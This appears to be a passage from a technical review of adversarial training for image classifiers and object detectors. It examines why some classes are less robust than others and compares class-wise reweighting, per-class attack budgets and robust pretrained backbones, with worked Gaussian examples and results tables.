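The average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the classes more than doubles, from 7.3 to 17.6 percentage points, so a wider gap does not require a general loss of accuracy. The gap widens because, once the attacker has shifted the data points, those of the easier class are about twice as dense at the old boundary as those of the harder class. Moving the boundary towards the harder class therefore corrects about two errors in the easier class for each one it adds in the harder class, so training that minimises the average error will move it that way.

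The example also shows two differences between the model and real networks. In the example, robust training makes the harder class less robust than before, whereas on CIFAR-10 it reduced the robust error of every class. In the basic model, the easier class's clean error also falls, but on CIFAR-10 it rose. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues address the second mismatch by adding many weak features, each small enough for an attacker to reverse. An ordinary classifier uses these features but a robust one has to ignore them, so robust training raises clean error for both classes, and by more for the harder one.

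The straight boundary is another simplification. When two Gaussian classes differ in spread, the best boundary is curved, so part of the gap may come from forcing it to be straight. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained a small non-linear network on simulated two-dimensional points. The Gaussian model also has only two classes, and only their difference in spread makes one harder than the other.

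### When one class is more common

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the reverse situation, in which two Gaussian classes have the same shape and spread but one is R times as common as the other. The centres can lie anywhere, and the shared spread can differ between directions. The paper measures accuracy disparity, the difference between the two classes' clean accuracy.

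Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and let r be the distance between the centres in units of the spread. The best ordinary classifier has these clean errors:

rarer class: Φ(−r/2 + ln R/r)

more common class: Φ(−r/2 − ln R/r)

For the best robust classifier they become:

rarer class: Φ(−m + ln R/s)

more common class: Φ(−m − ln R/s)

Hu and colleagues proved that m is at most r/2 and that s is smaller than r. The lower m raises the error of both classes, which is the general loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. The smaller s magnifies the ln R term, which widens the gap between the two errors.

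Suppose the centres lie at +2 and −2, both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. Then r = 4, s = 2 and m = 2. If the classes are equally common, each has a clean error of 2.3% under either kind of training. If one class is 16 times as common as the other, roughly the ratio of people to sofas in VOC, ordinary training gives clean errors of 9.6% for the rarer class and 0.4% for the more common one. Robust training raises the rarer class's clean error to 27.0% and cuts the other's to below 0.1%. Under attack, the robust classifier gets 65% of the rarer class wrong and less than 1% of the more common class.

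With R = 1 the logarithm is zero and the two errors are always equal, so this model can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10. It supports balancing the classes, because it shows that adversarial training can amplify an imbalance in the data. Either unequal spread or unequal numbers of examples can produce a gap alone. Detection datasets probably have both, but neither model covers the combination, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work.

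Their result also depends on the data being Gaussian. They repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. In that case, robust training adds nothing to the gap when R is large enough, because both kinds of classifier assign every point to the common class, and it narrows the gap when the centres are far enough apart. In experiments on handwritten digits, the extra gap from adversarial training grew as R rose from 1 to 10. On CIFAR-10, it fell to almost zero at R = 5 and R = 10, because even the ordinary classifier got nearly every image of the rarer class wrong. The theory covers only clean accuracy for linear classifiers with two classes, so it doesn't directly address differences in robustness.

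### Similar classes

Besides spread, similarity to another class could make a class hard. Benz and colleagues conjectured that this explains low accuracy on classes such as cats and dogs, which have very similar features. Their networks mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups of five, the classes in the "people" group were often confused with one another but almost never with reptiles.

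Tian and colleagues tested the idea by removing a class. Their adversarially trained network labelled 200 attacked cat images as dogs. After they retrained it without dog images, it classified 119 of the 200 correctly under attack, so the dog class accounts for much of the weakness on these images but not all of it.

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one robust classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat images and four non-animal classes. Cat was the least robust class in the first and the most robust in the second. Across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they also found that robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the other classes and had no apparent relation to its variance. This counts against variance as the main cause of uneven robustness on CIFAR-10, though ten classes are few for a correlation. Another limitation is that they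 measured distance inside a trained network, where two classes may be close together because the network failed to separate them. The cat experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on measured distances.

Similarity between classes can by itself make one class weaker than the others when there are three classes, but not when there are two, because similarity is mutual. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three equally spread Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle class is the hardest. Suppose the centres are at −4, 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the best boundaries are halfway between neighbours, at −2 and 1. The clean errors are 2.3%, 18.1% and 15.9%. If an attacker can move each point by 0.5, the best boundaries stay the same and the errors rise to 6.7%, 37.5% and 30.9%. The gap between the easiest and hardest class grows from about 16 to 31 points, although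 the classes are the same size. The middle class has neighbours on both sides, so the attack can push more of its points across a boundary.

How hard a class is to defend thus depends partly on the other classes in the dataset. Cats are hard to defend when the classifier must also recognise dogs and deer, however many images of each it sees. Although features shared between classes can cause this difficulty, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that they typically help robust classification, and that networks rely on them most when their robustness peaks during training.

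### From classifiers to detectors

If the same causes operate in detectors, class weights can remove only part of the unevenness. A detector trained on VOC has to separate cows from horses and sheep, and giving cow boxes more weight in the attack doesn't make cows look less like horses. Some categories would remain less robust than others even if every category had the same number of boxes in every image.

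This reasoning assumes that a detector under attack mostly confuses one category with another. A CIFAR-10 classifier can only fail this way, because it must assign a misclassified cat to one of the other nine classes. An SSD detector can also assign a box to the background class, and may then miss the object entirely. The similarity between cats and dogs explains why an attacker can turn one into the other, but not why a cat would disappear. Disappearance may depend more on the object's size, contrast and surroundings.

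Backgrounds affect robustness even in classifiers. Tian and colleagues found that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with white. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of attacked cat images labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136. Part of the cat class's apparent weakness therefore comes from the backgrounds in cat photos. The same could be true of cows in fields or bottles on crowded tables.

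Class frequency may also matter more in detectors than in balanced classifiers because of the background class. Background borders on every category and varies widely, and SSD trains on up to three background boxes for each box matched to an object. If every VOC object had the same number of matched boxes, background boxes would outnumber those for people by about 9 to 1 and those for sofas by about 148 to 1. In Hu and colleagues' model, robust training moves the boundary further towards the rarer class as this ratio grows, so the detector would miss sofas more readily than it would miss people. Applying a two-class linear model to a detector with 21 outputs is speculative, but it shows how a category could be less robust because it is rare, even if no other category resembles it.

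Classifiers and detectors are also scored differently. A classifier's accuracy on cats depends only on how it labels cat images, but a detector's AP for cats also falls when it reports cats that are not there. An attack that makes a detector label dogs as cats can therefore lower the AP of both categories, while one that makes it miss dogs lowers only the AP of dogs. Counting how many attacked objects are relabeled and how many are missed would help to tell the causes apart. If a detector mostly relabels attacked cows as horses or sheep, retraining it without those categories should make cows more robust, as removing dogs did for cats. If it mostly mistakes the cows for background, removing those categories should make little difference.

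## Class-wise weights, attack budgets and margins developed for classifiers

Researchers have tried to improve a classifier's performance on its weak classes by adjusting one of three settings for each class. A class weight makes errors on that class count for more in the training loss. A class budget raises or lowers ε, the limit on how much the training attack can change an image, for that class. A margin keeps the loss high until the network scores the correct class above the others by a set amount. On balanced data, researchers choose these settings based on how badly the classifier performs on each class. On long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the examples, they usually base them on how many examples each class has.

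### Weights that follow each class's errors

Benz and colleagues tried a simple rule for weighting classes. Every class starts with a weight of 1. After each pass through the training data, the weight rises by 0.05 if the class's accuracy is at or below the average and falls by 0.05 if it is above. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy for cats, the weakest class, by about 7 percentage points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes therefore lost an average of about 10 points.

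The rule may explain part of this drawback. It ignores how far a class is from the average and, as printed, sets no lower limit on weights, so a class that stays above average for 20 passes ends up with a weight of zero. Fixed weights were also inefficient, even in training without attacks. When Benz and colleagues gave cats ten times the weight of other classes, accuracy on cats rose only from 83.7% to 84.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.8%. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats to 97.0% but cut overall accuracy to 60.9%.

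Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of CIFAR-10, uses a more careful rule. It splits the robust error of each class into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attacker changes them. Each class has one weight for each part, and both weights follow the same update:

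φ_c ← φ_c + α × (E_c − E − τ)

Here E_c is the class's error on 300 held-out images, E is the average error over all classes, τ is the gap the developer will tolerate (5 or 7 percentage points), and α is 0.05. Training starts from a network that is already robust, then alternates between measuring these errors and training with the new weights. Unlike Benz and colleagues' rule, this rule raises a weight in proportion to the excess error and stops raising it once the gap is tolerable.

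Xu and colleagues tested this version, a version that changes the attack budgets instead, and a combination of the two. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for τ = 5 points, with error rates converted to accuracies. The "worst class only" row shows an older method from fairness research that gives extra weight to whichever class has the highest robust error.

| Training | Mean clean accuracy | Worst-class clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Highest boundary error |
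|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 | 55.9 |
| Extra weight, worst class only | 80.8 | 71.7 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 53.7 |
| FRL, weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| FRL, budgets | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 | 50.6 |
| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 | 44.5 |

Weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy by 9.4 points and lowered the mean by only 1.2. But almost all of this gain came from better accuracy on clean images, since the highest boundary error of any class barely changed. To find out why, Xu and colleagues varied the weight on the boundary error of a single class, deer, from 1 to 4.5 times that of the other classes. The boundary error for deer fell but the clean error rose, so the extra weight mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other without making deer more robust relative to the other classes.

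### Budgets that follow each class's errors

Raising the training budget for deer to as much as 2.5 times the usual value reduced their boundary error without raising their clean error. FRL therefore also updates a budget for each class:

ε_c ← ε_c × exp(α × (B_c − τ))

where B_c is the class's boundary error. Xu and colleagues limited the budget to 16, twice the strength of the test attack, because training on very large perturbations damages accuracy on clean images. Combining budgets with weights gave the best worst-class result in the table.

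Part of the improvement may come from stronger training attacks on every class rather than from better balance. The printed budget rule compares each class's boundary error B_c only with τ, whereas the weight rule compares each class with the average. Under plain adversarial training, even cars, the most robust class, had a boundary error of about 28%, far above a τ of 5%. Taken literally, the budget rule therefore enlarges every class's budget, which would raise robust accuracy for all classes and explain why the mean rose by 4.5 points when only the budgets changed.

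Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), which Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the budgets from the start of training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CFA as setting both the budget and the strength of regularisation for each class from that class's robust accuracy on validation images. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added CFA to plain adversarial training on two long-tailed datasets, each with a largest class ten times the size of its smallest. Average robust accuracy over the 80% of classes with the fewest images rose from 13.3% to 15.4% on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, but fell from 14.0% to 12.4% on 20 classes of TinyImageNet.

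### Training against the worst mixture of classes

Zhi and colleagues objected that most earlier methods choose class weights by rules of thumb and update them separately from the network. Their method, class-optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), finds the distribution of weights over classes that gives the highest expected loss, and trains the network to lower the loss under those weights. Without a limit, all the weight would go to the class with the highest loss, so CODAT restricts how far the weights can move from equal. For K classes with weights p_c, the chi-squared distance from equal weights, K × Σ (p_c − 1/K)², can be at most η.

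The opponent's best choice then has an exact formula:

p_c = (1/K) × [1 + √(η/V) × (R_c − R)]

where R_c is the average loss of class c on attacked images, and R and V are the mean and variance of these class losses. Substituting the weights back into the expected loss gives the quantity that the network minimises:

R + √η × √V

CODAT therefore minimises the mean class loss plus a penalty on the standard deviation between classes. If three classes have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 2, the mean is 1.25 and the variance is 0.1875. With η = 0.3, which Zhi and colleagues chose for a small network, the fourth class receives 49% of the weight and the others 17% each.

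The formula can produce negative weights when classes are very unequal. A class's weight becomes negative when its loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the mean. That is 1.8 standard deviations at η = 0.3 but only 1.1 at η = 0.8, the value Zhi and colleagues chose for a larger network. With negative weights, training would raise the loss of the easiest classes, which makes the classes more equal without helping the weak ones.

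Zhi and colleagues compared CODAT with earlier methods under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that needs no tuning and is less likely than PGD to overestimate robustness. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images and treats all classes alike. WAT (2023) concentrates training on the worst class. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

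| Training | Small network, mean | Small network, worst class | Large network, mean | Large network, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 18.8 | 47.5 | 22.3 |
| TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 | 52.2 | 27.7 |
| FRL | 46.1 | 26.4 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 | 50.1 | 30.3 |
| CODAT | 46.6 | 32.3 | 50.2 | 33.4 |

CODAT raised the worst class by 13.5 points on the small network while the mean fell by only 0.4, so reweighting doesn't have to lower the mean as much as Benz and colleagues found. However, the drop is this small partly because the comparison is with plain adversarial training, which is a weak baseline. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gained 7.8 points on the worst class of the small network and lost 2.9 on average. On the large network, TRADES, which has no class-specific settings, slightly outperformed FRL on the worst class, so a better general defence can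 help weak classes as much as some methods built for them.

The trade-off also remained when Zhi and colleagues varied η from 0.1 to 2. Mean robust accuracy fell steadily as η grew, while worst-class accuracy rose and then fell. CODAT improved worst-class accuracy much less when there were many classes. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 1% to 2%, equivalent to one more correct image out of the 100 test images in each class.

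### Corrections for unequal class sizes

Weights based on measured errors can help any weak class, whatever the reason. Corrections based on class size have no effect when all classes are the same size, so they can't help the cat class in ordinary CIFAR-10. Researchers test these corrections on long-tailed versions of standard datasets, made by discarding more and more images from successive classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

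Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, made the first systematic study of this setting and proposed RoBal. An ordinary classifier tends to give common classes higher scores partly because it learns larger weights for them. RoBal removes this advantage by scoring each class only on the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, which gives a score between −1 and 1. It then adds a margin for each pair of classes. With the settings from one of Wu and colleagues' most robust runs, the margin between the correct class y and a rival class i is

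m = 0.12 × ln(n_i/n_y) + 0.03 × ln(n_i/n_min) + 0.1

where n is the number of training images in a class and n_min is the size of the smallest class. The training loss treats the rival's score as if it were higher by m. At an imbalance ratio of 50, an image from the rarest class must score about 0.69 higher on its own class than on the most common one just to break even. An image from the most common class can score 0.37 lower on its own class than on the rarest and still break even.

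The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

| Imbalance ratio | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, RoBal | Robust, adversarial training | Robust, RoBal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| 20 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| 50 | 62.3 | 73.9 | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| 100 | 56.7 | 68.1 | 26.0 | 29.0 |

RoBal's advantage over plain adversarial training on clean images grew from less than 2 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 to more than 11 at ratios of 50 and 100. Its advantage under attack was between 3 and 6 points throughout, with no clear trend. Correcting for class size thus recovers a lot of clean accuracy when the imbalance is large, but much less robustness. RoBal also includes a TRADES-style penalty, so its advantage doesn't come only from the margins.

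A more imbalanced dataset also has fewer images in total, which could lower accuracy by itself. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects by training on a small balanced dataset with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. Accuracy fell fairly uniformly across classes with the small balanced dataset, but declined clearly from common to rare classes with the long-tailed one. Long-tailed training made the most common classes even more robust than training on the full balanced dataset did, because the network became biased towards them. Cats, still fairly common in the long-tailed dataset, also did better than with balanced data despite having fewer training images, because outnumbering the rarer classes partly offset their difficulty. This is strong evidence that frequency affects robustness when the imbalance is large, here a ratio of 50.

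Weights can also follow class size. The usual formula uses the effective number of examples, on the reasoning that each additional image of a class adds less new information than the last:

weight = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

With β = 0.9999, an image from a class of 100 receives about 40 times the weight of an image from a class of 5,000, instead of 50 times. Wu and colleagues applied this weighting to the training loss at an imbalance ratio of 50, which raised robust accuracy from 29.3% to 34.5% under PGD but only from 28.2% to 29.0% under AutoAttack.

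Most of the improvement under PGD was therefore not real. Wu and colleagues explain that a method can produce such false gains by changing the scale of the network's scores without making the network more robust. If the scores become very large, the network assigns the correct class a probability of almost 1, and the gradient that PGD uses vanishes. If they become very small, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and PGD moves every image of a class in the same general direction regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues' detector results rely on PGD, so a method that changes the scale of a detector's scores could produce false gains there too.

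Li, Xu and Zhang introduced REAT in 2023. It uses effective numbers to make the attacked training images more balanced across classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at a ratio of 50, REAT scored 27.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.2% for plain adversarial training and 28.9% for RoBal.

### Equal weight for every class in the score

Counting all test images equally can hide weak classes when the test set is also long-tailed. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes balanced robustness, which is the plain average of each class's robust accuracy and the classifier's counterpart to robust mAP. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. For AT-BSL, a 2024 method that adds a count-based correction to adversarial training, ordinary robust accuracy rose from 35.0% to 45.8% as the imbalance ratio increased from 10 to 100, while balanced robustness fell from 25.3% to 18.3%.

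Wang and colleagues' method, TAET, trains on clean images for 40 epochs, then on attacked images for another 60. In the second stage, it adds three equally weighted terms: the mean of the class losses, their variance, and the sum of the squared shares that each class contributes to the total loss. Although TAET is meant for long-tailed data, it identifies weak classes by their loss and never uses their size. The attack uses the ordinary loss, so the balancing affects only the network's updates.

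Wang and colleagues measured the following robust accuracies under 20-step PGD for the five rarest classes at a ratio of 10, listed from most to least common.

| Training | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14.7 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 10 | 25.7 |
| REAT | 16.2 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 20.2 | 17 | 24.0 |
| RoBal | 23.7 | 25.8 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 20 | 27.1 |
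| AT-BSL | 23.0 | 27.0 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 19 | 26.9 |
| TAET | 23.7 | 34.8 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 27 | 35.2 |

TAET matched or beat every other method in the table on all five classes. It only tied with RoBal on dogs, which became its weakest class even though the training set has nearly three times as many dogs as trucks. Rarity and inherent difficulty both limit robustness here. The figures for trucks are uncertain because the test set appears to contain only 100 trucks, which would explain why the figures are all whole percentages. TAET's 7-point lead over RoBal on trucks would then be a difference of 7 images.

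The count-based methods look less successful under AutoAttack. RoBal and REAT reached a balanced robustness of 24.1% and 22.7%, no better than the 24.3% of plain adversarial training, while TAET reached 30.6%. But with a larger network and an imbalance ratio of 50, Zhang and colleagues found that TAET scored 27.9%, a point below RoBal. The ranking evidently depends on the network and the degree of imbalance. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with a natural imbalance ratio of 59, TAET scored 21.7% and AT-BSL 21.0%, both well ahead of TRADES at 10.5%.

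### Larger budgets for rarer classes

Zhang and colleagues' method, RobustLT, corrects for class size through the attack budget. They analysed a linear classifier with two Gaussian classes of equal spread, one of them K times as common as the other. Giving the rarer class a larger training budget pushes the decision boundary away from it, and with the right difference between the budgets both classes have the same error. The difference they derived grows roughly with √(ln K). For several classes, they set the budget to

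ε_c = (1 − α) × ε + α × ε × √(ln K_c) / M

K_c is the size of the largest class divided by that of class c, and M is the average of √(ln K) over all training images. Dividing by M keeps the average budget over the images at ε. With ten classes, an imbalance ratio of 50, ε = 8 and α = 0.3, the budget is 5.6 for the most common class and 12.9 for the rarest. RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero during the first part of training, because early changes to the network make the attacked images vary a lot from one step to the next.

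Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six other methods. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, it raised every method's mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. It also improved RoBal and REAT, which already correct for class size. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10, it raised robust accuracy under PGD on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3%. These gains come from both the class budgets and the gradual start, so the budgets alone account for only part of them.

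VOC has about 16 people for every sofa, which is within the range of imbalance that Wu and colleagues tested, though nearer the end where count-based corrections made little difference to clean accuracy. COCO's imbalance ratio of about 1,300 is far above that range. Using effective numbers with β = 0.9999 instead of raw counts would shrink these ratios to about 9 for VOC and 51 for COCO, so the choice of formula matters much more on COCO.

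### Several classes under one perturbation

In a classifier, a class budget applies to each image of that class, but in a detector, a person and a bottle in the same photograph share one perturbation. If the person's budget is 6 and the bottle's is 12, the developer has to decide what budget to use for the whole image.

One option is a mask that allows changes of up to 12 inside the bottle's box and up to 6 elsewhere. PGD can handle this by clipping the change to each pixel at that pixel's limit. But boxes overlap, especially when the person is holding the bottle, and the detector also uses pixels outside a box to recognise what is in it, so a strong perturbation on the bottle would also affect detection of the person. The mask could also mislead the network, which might learn that heavily perturbed areas contain rare objects. That clue would be missing at test time if the attacker used a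 uniform budget.

The alternative is to use one budget per image, such as the largest or the average of the budgets for the classes present. Taking the largest trains people with the bottle budget whenever the two appear together, which removes part of the intended difference between the classes. Using one budget per image is harmless when the image contains a single class, but it would affect most of the training data on COCO.

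Class weights, by contrast, can do more in a detector than in a classifier. On an image with a single label, a weight leaves the PGD attack unchanged, just as CWA and OWA coincide on single-class images, so in a classifier it can work only through the training loss. In a detector, it can also determine which of several objects the attack favours, as in Chen and colleagues' class-wise attack.

Wu and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this. When they applied effective-number weights only to the attack, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.8% to 21.1%, whereas applying them only to the training loss raised it to 27.8%. However, they combined the weights with focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. Since the effective-number weights alone can't alter the attack on a single-label image, the drop most likely came from the focal loss.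 The experiment is therefore not evidence against class-wise attacks on detectors. The successes of FRL and CODAT don't support such attacks either, because both methods weight the training loss, which the printed version of CWAT leaves unweighted.

### Background boxes and false detections

In a detector, a method based on class counts also needs a rule for background boxes. If it leaves them out, it corrects the imbalance between people and sofas but not the much larger one between sofas and background. If it counts background as another class, the correction becomes extreme. With 148 background boxes for every sofa box, a full correction for class size would multiply the odds of "sofa" against "background" by 148, so a box with a 1% chance of being a sofa would get a score of about 60%.

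This might hardly change the AP for sofas. AP depends on the order of the detections within a class, and multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves that order unchanged. The order can shift only if a third class, such as chairs, is also a plausible label for the box. In classifiers, by contrast, this kind of correction directly improves accuracy. At a ratio of 50, Wu and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.3% just by adjusting each class's score after training. To gain much AP, a detector has to separate sofas from everything else better, which shifting the scores doesn't do.

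False detections are another obstacle. If an attacked detector finds 60 of the 100 bottles in a test set and reports no false ones, the AP is 60. If one false bottle ranks just ahead of each correct one, the AP falls to 30, although the detector finds the same bottles. Many of the false ones may come from images without bottles, where a class-balanced loss gives the bottle class no weight. The loss on those boxes counts towards the background or the object actually there. Two classes with equal average losses on their own boxes can therefore have very different APs, and giving a class more weight can lower its AP if the detector starts to report it too readily.

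Setting the weights from measured AP instead of the loss would account for false detections. FRL's update rule would work with any measure of error, including the gap between a class's robust AP and the average, but it is difficult to find enough held-out objects to measure that gap. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 images per class, but the combined VOC training data contain only 814 sofas, and COCO's rarest class has 198 objects. CODAT avoids held-out data by computing each class's average loss within a training batch, which works for ten equally common classes in batches of 128 images. With batches of 32 images on COCO, the rarest class would appear in at most about one batch in 19, so its weight would have to come from a running average across batches.

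## The case for improving shared features instead of balancing classes

A detector can be fragile even when it has only one category to find. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary SSD to find runways in flight simulator images. It scored 95.1 on clean images and 2.6 under an attack on its classification loss. Class weights could not have helped, because there was no other category to balance against runways.

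A detector uses the same backbone features, such as edges, textures and object parts, to detect every category. If a small perturbation can distort those features, it can harm any category, and changing the class weights may only shift errors from one category to another. On this view, the best way to improve robustness on categories such as cows or bottles is to make the shared features harder to disturb, through better pre-training, a different architecture or more varied attacks during training.

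### Retesting CWAT with smaller steps

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who rebuilt CWAT, MTD and vanilla adversarial training and tested all three in the same way. They attacked each detector on VOC with 20 PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. They tested SSD and, on larger images, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

Smaller steps make a stronger test because a gradient describes the loss only near the current image. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel's value rises by 3. With steps of 8, the attacker alternates between raising the value by 8 and returning it to its starting point. With steps of 2, the increase goes from 0 to 2 to 4 and then alternates between 2 and 4, staying within 1 of the peak. Steps can also be too small. Twenty steps of 0.8, a tenth of the budget, are just enough to cross the permitted range once, which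 leaves little room to correct an early mistake.

Under this test, the class weights made almost no difference. On SSD, CWAT scored 21.0 under A_cls and vanilla training scored 20.7. On Faster R-CNN, the scores were 19.1 and 19.0, respectively. Under the class-wise attack, CWAT did slightly worse than vanilla training on Faster R-CNN (20.8 against 21.8), although it trains on that attack.

Even this test may overestimate robustness. Li and colleagues left out AutoAttack because it runs slowly on detectors and includes attacks designed for classifiers. Scores from older, milder tests still influence comparisons. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ranks AARD, under its other name RobustDet, above MTD and CWAT, even though AARD failed against attacks with smaller steps.

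### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually start a detector from a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. MTD, CWAT and AARD all did this and introduced attacked images only when training on the detection data. Li and colleagues argued that such a backbone is vulnerable from the start, and that detection datasets are too small to teach it robust features. Their recipe has three parts:

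1. Start with a backbone that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked detection images, using "free" adversarial training with four repeats and the AdamW optimiser.
3. Give the backbone a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the detector, so that it keeps the robustness it already has.

Adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but developers can download backbones that others have trained.

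| Backbone at the start | Training | SSD clean | SSD A_cls | SSD CWA | Faster R-CNN clean | Faster R-CNN A_cls | Faster R-CNN CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Vanilla | 54.8 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Robust, with the recipe | Vanilla | 58.2 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
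| Robust, with the recipe | MTD | 58.3 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Robust, with the recipe | CWAT | 57.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 33.7 |

The recipe raised scores under A_cls by 4.5 to 6.7 points on SSD and by about 13 on Faster R-CNN, and it also improved clean scores. Switching from vanilla training to CWAT gained at most 2.5 points, on SSD with the robust backbone (27.7 versus 25.2). With that detector, the gain was only 1.4 points under the class-wise attack and 0.1 under A_reg. Li and colleagues report one score per detector, so CWAT's lead could be due to chance. If it is real, class weights may still help once the features are better, at least on SSD.

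A further experiment on Faster R-CNN, using only vanilla adversarial training, separates the parts of the recipe:

| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean VOC images | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained on clean VOC images | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
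| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | AdamW | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The row where the backbone's learning rate is zero is the best evidence for the shared-features view. That backbone learned nothing from VOC, so the dataset's surplus of people could not have shaped its features. Yet the detector scored 10 points higher under attack than one whose backbone had trained on attacked VOC images. The imbalance could still affect the rest of the detector, which trained on VOC.

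Robust features are also easy to lose. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the robust backbone's advantage shrank to about one point. Li and colleagues found that extra training could not replace robust pre-training, since the robustness of a detector with an ordinary backbone levelled off well below what the recipe achieved.

### Does a better backbone always help?

Li and colleagues applied the recipe to three very different detectors on COCO, using vanilla adversarial training with a budget of 4. AP50 under A_cls rose from 18.6 to 25.5 on Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 25.2 on FCOS, which has no default boxes, and from 18.4 to 27.7 on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. The three detectors ended up with similar scores despite their different designs.

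Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network that was also more robust on ImageNet, raised all three to about 32. The newer architecture alone could explain this gain, so comparing two versions of ConvNeXt-T is more informative. One version classified 44.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly and the other 48.8%. Detectors built on the more robust version scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under A_cls.

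Li and colleagues suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass through a network, so it is best to suppress them early. They tested this by splitting a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of parameters and adversarially training only one of them. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. The result fits the explanation, although it comes from a 100-class classifier rather than a detector.

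The attacks also mostly caused errors that can affect any category. In all three COCO detectors, A_cls mainly caused missed objects and detections where there was only background. This favours the shared-features view, since every category has to stand out from the background, and makes similarity between categories less likely to be the main cause of the damage. But the breakdown covers COCO as a whole, so a few categories could still fail mainly because detectors confuse them with similar ones.

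Robustness on ImageNet doesn't always predict robustness in detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared backbones trained on unlabelled images. With the backbones frozen, a person detector built on VICReg lost 84% of its score under attack, compared with 75% for the two best detectors. VICReg's classification results would not have predicted this. The paper concludes that the design of the whole detector may matter more than the backbone. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' recipe, because these pre-training methods don't use attacked images, but it limits how far their conclusion extends.

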